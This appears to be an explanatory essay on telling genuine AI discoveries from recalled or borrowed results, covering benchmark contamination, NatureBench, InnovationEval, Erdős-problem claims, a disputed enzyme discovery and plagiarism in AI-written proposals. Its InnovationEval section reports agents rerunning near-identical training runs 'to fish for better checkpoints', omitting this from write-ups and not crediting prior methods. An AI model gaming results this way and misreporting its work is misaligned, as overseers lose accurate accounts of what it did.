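| Model | Score on older tasks | Score on newer tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the older tasks | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Trained before both sets | 50 | 42 | 8 |

The unexposed model's fall of 8 points can't come from memory, so it serves as an estimate of how much harder the newer tasks are. Subtracting it from the exposed model's fall leaves 12 points:

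effect of exposure = (80 − 60) − (50 − 42) = 12

This method, called difference-in-differences, doesn't require the two models to be equally good, but it assumes that the change in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. If the newer tasks instead lower every score by the same proportion, the exposed model would have scored 60 × 50/42, or about 71, on the older tasks without exposure, so the effect of exposure is about 9 points.

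The assumption can fail badly when the unexposed model is much weaker. Suppose the weak model solves only easy tasks and the strong one solves easy and medium tasks. The older set is 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard. The newer set is 42% easy, 18% medium and 40% hard. The models would then get the scores in the table even though exposure had no effect.

One test is to compare the models separately at each level of difficulty, measured by how often human contestants solved each problem. In the example, neither model's score would change within any level, so the apparent 12-point effect would disappear.

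Zhang and Stadie propose another test, which uses tasks newer than both models. If the stronger model's lead still shrinks over time on these tasks, exposure isn't the reason. Suppose it shrinks by half a point a month, and the older and newer sets are 12 months apart on average. Difficulty and recency would then explain 6 of the 12 points.

The 12-point estimate also has sampling error. With 100 tasks in each set and independent results, its 95% interval is about ±19 points. Narrowing that to ±5 points would take roughly 1,400 tasks per set.

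*CleanScore* (2026) used this method after deliberately training models on leaked questions. Results on unleaked material still changed by 1 to 7 points, so part of a 12-point estimate could be ordinary variation. In one failed attempt, the trained model's accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 22 points relative to the unleaked ones, so a low estimate doesn't show that a model had no exposure.

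A suitable unexposed model is often hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined data on 12 models and found that for most benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the test. Exposed models also tend to be more capable because they are newer. The paper found a stable effect only with a benchmark released midway through the range of training cutoffs, so that exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

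### Private tasks and unsolved problems

Tasks that researchers write themselves and never publish don't need to be newer than the model's training data. A model can't have trained on the solutions unless they have leaked, though a new task may still resemble a published one. Testing a company's hosted model makes the tasks less private, because it sends the questions to that company, and the agent's traces may contain complete solutions. Outsiders also can't check whether private tasks are fair.

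Unsolved problems can stay public because there is no known solution to leak. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved questions from mathematical research. A correct solution is much stronger evidence of new work than a medal in an old competition, provided the problem really was unsolved. Failure is less informative, because nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is.

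A third option is to take a solved research problem and hide the solution. For *NatureBench*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned 90 papers from Nature-family journals into tasks. They searched about 5,500 papers published between 2022 and 2025 for ones with public data and a result that a program could score. The agent receives the data and a description of the problem, but isn't told which paper the problem comes from or what method the paper used. It has four hours and usually one graphics processor, and it can't search the web.

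Because the papers use many different measures, *NatureBench* converts each result to a relative gap. When higher scores are better, this is:

g = (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

A g of zero or more counts as matching the published result, and a g above 0.1 counts as clearly beating it. If a paper reported a score of 0.80 and the agent scores 0.90, g is 0.125. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, matched the published result on 47.8% of tasks and clearly beat it on 17.8%.

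These tasks are recent, but they aren't newer than the training data of models released in 2026, which may include many or all of the papers. Hiding the paper prevents the agent from reading it during the run but doesn't prevent the model from recalling it from training. A judge model checks for shortcuts such as invented outputs and answers recovered from the data, but not for recall of a published method.

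The agents' choice of methods is some evidence that they did not recall the papers. Across 900 runs by ten of the models, 45.5% of the successes came from turning the scientific problem into a familiar prediction task, and only 9.0% came from solutions aligned with the paper's method. The agents may still have recalled the familiar techniques from other work.

Having the paper wasn't enough for success either. In a separate check, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the source paper and told it to reproduce the method faithfully. It came within 5% of the published result, or did better, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the paper, and free to choose any method, it fully matched the published result on 33. Remembering a method may therefore help less here than in a coding task that a few remembered lines can solve.

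Brilliantov and colleagues also tested their agent, Malena, on 40 of these tasks, partly to address possible contamination of MLE-bench. Malena beat the published result on 21.7% of them with GLM 5.2 and 26.7% with Kimi K3, counting the submission that scored best on the hidden test. NatureBench is newer than MLE-bench, but its papers could still have been in both models' training data. Comparing results on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff would be a better check.

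### InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, designed InnovationEval around a paper that the tested models had not seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Agents built on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and no internet access, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first results.

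The researchers compared each agent's improvement with SDPO's, then checked where the improvement came from. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Its technique also made training much slower. The researchers credited it with 15% after accounting for the extra time and counting only the part of the method that followed the task's rules. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

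Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. In its trace, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Both agents barely acknowledged earlier work in their write-ups, even where their reasoning showed that they had based their methods on it. Someone who read only the write-ups would have overestimated both the improvement and its novelty.

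Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score in the evaluation with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never credited the technique, but its trace shows that it searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye conclude that most of its score came from memorisation. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several poor results.

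The same task therefore tested whether two models could invent the idea, while for their successors, released only months later, it mostly tested whether they could implement it. Neither successor matched the original paper. Fable 5 also failed to match it when the researchers gave it the paper's text, so the idea was hard to implement even when the model didn't have to invent it.

These are early results from a single paper, and the comparison is demanding because SDPO is a successful technique that its inventors chose to publish, while other researchers' failed ideas are left out. A larger set of new papers would show how often agents can match a typical published advance. Someone would still have to trace the agent's method for each paper back to earlier work, because a post-cutoff task rules out recall of that paper's solution but not of earlier techniques.

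### Models trained only on old text

Another approach is to move the training cutoff back by a century. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so a model that passed could not have recalled it unless later text had entered its training data.

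Several groups have built models from old text, though none is close to passing such a test. The largest in the table below, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, introduce TypewriterLM and compare it with other models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science tests:

| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy |
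|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Guessing would score about 25%. The modern questions put the older models at a disadvantage, but a model that gets more than half of them wrong is very unlikely to derive a new theory of gravity.

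The shortage of old text is part of the reason. TypewriterLM's training data contains 54 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the 4.6 trillion used for OLMo 2 32B. Almost all of it comes from scanned library books, and only 70 million tokens come from Royal Society scientific papers. It is also entirely in English, while Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German. Other groups have built historical models in other languages. For example, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trains models on Polish text from before 1918.

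### Finding leaks of later text

Scans of old books can contain newer text, such as library stamps, web addresses and notes by modern editors, which Luo and colleagues tried to filter out. They report that an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930 could name the US president of 1936.

Later text can also enter through other stages of training, such as building the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from a collection of text, and *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that one built from modern text may use fewer tokens for terms that became common only later. TypewriterLM therefore has its own tokenizer, built from its old texts.

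Teaching a model to follow instructions is another risk, because developers usually use examples written by modern people or models. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies the date cutoff to these examples as well as the main training text. Luo and colleagues went further by limiting each answer to words from a passage published before the cutoff, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions to fit these answers, and people reviewed the questions for later knowledge.

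To check the finished model, they collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how surprising the model found a description of each:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / (length in bytes)

Surprise was higher for events after the cutoff in the historical models, but changed little over time in the modern model Llama 3.1 8B. In a second check, the researchers asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. A correct account of an event after a model's cutoff indicates a leak.

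These checks would catch a broad leak of modern text but might miss the few pages that matter for Hassabis's test. A single modern footnote explaining general relativity would hardly affect a model's average surprise at thousands of political and military events. Researchers could search the training data for the theory's later vocabulary and give the model part of the theory's equations to complete.

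They would also need to decide how much help to give in the prompt. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration have equivalent local effects, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. Choosing these facts from everything known at the time was part of the discovery. A prompt that puts them side by side, or asks whether gravity might be a property of space and time, would give away part of the answer.

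## Disputed discoveries and expert searches of the literature

Agents also produce results outside any benchmark, such as a proof of a conjecture or an unfamiliar pattern in DNA. These results have no reference solution, so checking whether they are new requires searching the literature. The search usually needs an expert, because the same idea may appear under another name or as a passing remark in a paper about something else.

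### Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions scattered through his papers and other sources. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects them and marks each one as open or solved. By the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim then grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote of ten such problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

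Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

GPT-5's work was useful. In a section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke report that it located published solutions to ten Erdős problems and published partial progress on ten more. They add that mathematicians have wasted a good deal of effort on Erdős problems that others had already solved. But GPT-5 had looked up these results at run time, and Weil's post presented them as new work.

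### Google DeepMind's attempt at 700 problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what was left after each round of checking:

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Marked open on Bloom's site | 700 |
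| Aletheia's own checker considered the answer possibly correct | 212 |
| Mathematicians, mostly from other specialities, kept the answer | 27 |
| Specialists confirmed that it correctly addressed the intended problem | 13 |
| Nobody had found an earlier solution | 4 |

The mathematicians could definitively mark 200 of the 212 answers as right or wrong, and 137 were wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have meant, which often made it trivial. The remaining 13 fall into four groups:

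| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| First known solution to the whole problem | 2 |
| First known solution to part of it | 2 |
| Aletheia's own solution, but people later found another in the literature | 4 |
| Aletheia reported that the literature already contained a solution | 5 |

The team spent longest finding out whether a solution already existed and whether the answer addressed the right question, which was harder than checking the proofs. At one stage nine solutions seemed new. That number fell as the team searched the literature, again when it showed the solutions to outside experts, and again after publication. Each time, the number fell because earlier solutions were found in the literature, not because of a mistake in the mathematics.

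Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They think it plausible that people had found all the remaining solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed unimportant. They believe none of the four would make a research paper by itself, although one, the solution to problem 1051, led to a paper after Aletheia and human mathematicians generalised it.

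### Rediscovery and "subconscious plagiarism"

Aletheia produced four solutions that people later found in the literature. It may have reached them independently or recalled them. Feng and colleagues read the agent's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken any of the four directly from the published versions. They lean towards independent rediscovery but accept that the model could have absorbed the solutions in training, perhaps through an intermediate source. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training data without crediting it.

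The risk differs from problem to problem. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad questions circulate widely online with worked solutions, so a model may well have trained on this one. The answer to problem 1089 appears in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose writers seem not to have realised that they had settled an Erdős problem. A model would be less likely to remember that remark and connect it to the question.

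GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a system that writes machine-checkable proofs, later produced the same counterexample to problem 397 as Aletheia. The match doesn't favour either discovery or recall, because two models could both work out a simple counterexample or both remember it.

Even a new result may use someone else's method. GPT-5.2 Pro also solved problems 205, 401, 728 and 729. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce those results and also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. The solution to problem 205 resembles a rough argument that a user had posted on the problem's discussion page. These solutions are better evidence that the model can adapt a known argument than that it can invent one.

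### How much an empty search proves

A result may not be new even if experts search for an earlier solution and find none. Suppose half of an agent's correct solutions to obscure problems are already in print, roughly the share in the DeepMind study (four of the eight that Aletheia worked out itself). Suppose also that experts find 80% of the earlier solutions that exist. Of 100 solutions, they would find a source for 40, miss the source for 10, and correctly find nothing for the other 50. A solution for which they find no source would therefore have a 17% chance (10/60) of already being in print.

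For a famous problem, the starting probability is much lower. If only 2% of such solutions were already in print, the same search would reduce the chance to 0.4%. AI systems have moved on to better-known problems since the DeepMind study. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) surveys results that include order 668 of the Hadamard conjecture, a conjecture about grids of plus and minus ones. Order 668 had been the smallest open case since 2005, and specialists had been watching it, so they would probably have noticed a published answer.

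OpenAI published results on ten open problems in August 2026, each with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. Such a certificate establishes that a proof is correct but not that it is new, because a proof copied from an old journal would pass the same check.

### Catalogues of AI results

After the events of October 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao set up a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It has separate categories for finding an existing paper, solving part of a problem and solving all of it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, treats the wiki as a record of varied activity and judges individually how each problem was chosen, how the result was checked and where it came from.

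Such records go out of date quickly. The same survey lists five apparently new solutions and eight from the literature for the DeepMind study, presumably based on an earlier version of the paper. The version of 5 February 2026 gives four and nine. The survey's 13 out of 700 shouldn't be read as a success rate, since nobody knows how many of the 700 problems were already solved or badly stated.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examines 50 claims about open problems, 14 of them about Erdős problems. For each claim, it records the date of the conjecture, the AI models involved and whether the outcome was a proof or a disproof. It treats the list as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems that AI has solved.

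*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, reviews its entries again to deal with the same difficulty. One review removed a group-theory problem because the answer was already in the literature, and moved four problems solved in 2026 to a separate set for testing rediscovery. Catalogues like these would be more useful if they also recorded who had searched for earlier solutions, where and when. Readers could then see how thoroughly each result had been checked, if at all.

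### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

In mathematics, the earlier solution was usually in print. A dispute in biology in September 2026 concerned work that nobody had published.

Anthropic's biologists asked agents built on Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems containing reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

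Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a reverse transcriptase enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so the claim of discovery depends on the repeats and the partner gene.

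Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to the company's technical report, agents ran the search alone, and human researchers then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings, but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given Claude unpublished information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which relays the Times's reporting, Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

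Mestre told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding," according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He finds it more plausible that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The first point doesn't conflict with Mestre's account, because his team hadn't published. The other two, if true, would rule out the most direct ways his conversations could have led to the discovery, but outsiders have only the company's statement as evidence.

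### Records that could settle the dispute

The dispute combines questions about who was first, where Claude's finding came from and how much people guided it. Different records bear on each:

| Question | Most useful record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Copenhagen team find the same system first? | Dated drafts, analyses and conversations with Claude | Mestre's team |
| Was the team's work in Claude's training data? | The full training data, with a log of its sources | Anthropic |
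| Did Anthropic's biologists see the team's work? | Access logs for the team's accounts | Anthropic |
| How did the agent find the repeats? | The original instructions and complete traces | Anthropic |

An independent biologist could compare the Copenhagen drafts with Anthropic's report under a confidentiality agreement. The biologist would need to check both the partner gene and the repeats, because a team could have known about one without the other. If the drafts describe both, Mestre's team was first, but that alone wouldn't show that Claude had drawn on the team's work.

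An auditor could search the training data for distinctive details from the drafts. The team's nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", is a good search term if it appears near "reverse transcriptase", since the word also means a giant stadium screen. If the search covered every stage of training and found nothing, that would be strong evidence that the model did not recall the team's work. A match would show that the model had been exposed to the work, but not that it had used it.

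The traces are the best evidence of how the agent reached its finding. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, report that the traces show Claude noticing the repeats while reading the DNA itself, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Anyone who looks at the data can see the repeats, and Mestre's team had evidently seen them without Anthropic's agents. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". Two groups could therefore quite easily find the same thing independently.

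The traces reveal less about why the agent thought the pattern worth pursuing, because a model that had learned of its importance in training might give the same reasons. Researchers could investigate this by inserting artificial repeats beside other enzymes, where no earlier work describes any, and running the search again. If the agent noticed and pursued these as readily as the real ones, the discovery could be explained without memory of the Copenhagen work. Recall would become more plausible if the agent regularly passed over the artificial repeats.

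The instructions help show how much people directed the work. A request to look for new reverse transcriptase systems leaves much more to the agent than a request to look for repeats next to these particular enzymes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, so the wording of the request and the choice of follow-up work matter.

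### Borrowed ideas in AI-written research

Published sources can be just as hard to find if a model describes their ideas in new words. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 experts in language processing to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them, all proposals on topics the experts knew well. Other researchers had already presented the remaining 14 as examples of what AI could do. Four were proposals from a study by Si and colleagues, and ten were papers from a system called The AI Scientist.

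Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted a 4 or a 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm it.

By this standard, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were plagiarised. Including six more cases, whose source authors couldn't be reached, raises the share to 36%. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples. One proposed a "resonance graph" for estimating how certain a language model is of its answers. The same thing appeared in an earlier paper as a weighted adjacency matrix, and the other steps matched too. Expert reviewers in the original study had rated the proposals for novelty without noticing the plagiarism,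 probably because nobody had asked them to look for a source.

The confirmation step matters because experts who are told to expect plagiarism may see too much of it. Judging from the published scores, source authors gave a verdict on 18 suspected cases and lowered the scores of six below the threshold. If they had confirmed the unverified cases at the same rate, the total would be about 16 documents, or 32%. With only 50 documents, the 95% interval around the confirmed 24% is also wide, from about 14% to 37%.

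Gupta and Pruthi consider their figure a lower bound, since the experts had limited time and may have missed sources. This is reasonable if the figure is read as a count of documents that resemble earlier work. It is less clear how much of the resemblance is specific to AI, because the experts didn't search for the sources of human-written proposals in the same way. Many human proposals also adapt two or three earlier papers, though their writers usually cite them.

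The models were also much weaker than current ones, but the problem seems to persist, since the 2026 agents in InnovationEval barely credited earlier methods either.

### Automated searches for sources

A program that could find these sources would make expert searches much cheaper. To test several candidates, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o turn 480 published papers into disguised proposals, so that the source of each was known. They tested two of the tools on only 36 of these:

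| Method | Plagiarised proposals detected |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching an academic database | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, searching an academic database | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| OpenScholar, a research search tool | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | 0% |

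The models usually recognised a borrowed idea when they were given both documents. Finding the source paper was harder. These tests were easier than real cases because each proposal came from a single paper. Among the real documents with confirmed sources, OpenScholar found the source in one case and Turnitin in none.

Every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so it measures only how many plagiarised proposals a method catches, and a program that flagged everything would score 100%. A fair test would add original proposals, count the false alarms, and use current models, which search far better than those of early 2025. GPT-5 has found forgotten solutions to Erdős problems, which suggests that an agent could now do much of the searching while an expert judges what it finds.

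### Strengths and limits of expert search

An expert can recognise an idea that shares no wording or code with its source. In the electricity competition, a specialist in retail forecasting might know the winners' holiday correction from an old paper about supermarket sales, where it has a different name and appears only as a formula. A code detector or an exact search of the training data would miss that match. The expert can also explain which parts of the agent's method are in the paper.

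Expert literature searches take time from people who have little to spare. Examining 50 documents in a single field took 13 experts. DeepMind's mathematicians needed help from outside specialists for 27 candidates, and people still found earlier solutions after publication. Checking every solution in a large benchmark this way would be impractical, but a developer could check a random sample, along with any result it plans to announce as a discovery.

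Experts also cannot find sources they have no access to. The Copenhagen drafts were private, so no search of journals would have found them. Other sources are public but obscure, such as a thesis in another language, a forum thread or a remark in a paper on a different subject. A model may have trained on some of these. Experts who know only the main journals are most likely to miss them, and an idea the agent recalled from one would then look original.

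A search also needs a baseline from human work. Researchers could give experts a mix of AI-written and human-written proposals, in the same format and without labels, and ask them to search equally hard for the source of each. If the experts found close sources for 24% of the AI proposals and 10% of the human ones, the 14-point difference would be a better measure of the problem than the 24% alone. Including some proposals with known sources would show how often the experts miss a source.

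Even a perfect match with an older paper doesn't prove that the agent copied it. In 1947 the mathematician Marshall Hall published a counterexample to one of Erdős's conjectures, decades before Erdős posed it. Erdős evidently didn't know about the counterexample, and a mathematician or an agent could find it without reading Hall's paper. The earlier date rules out a claim to be first. Establishing whether the agent drew on the paper requires evidence about its training data, its trace and what it does when the task changes.
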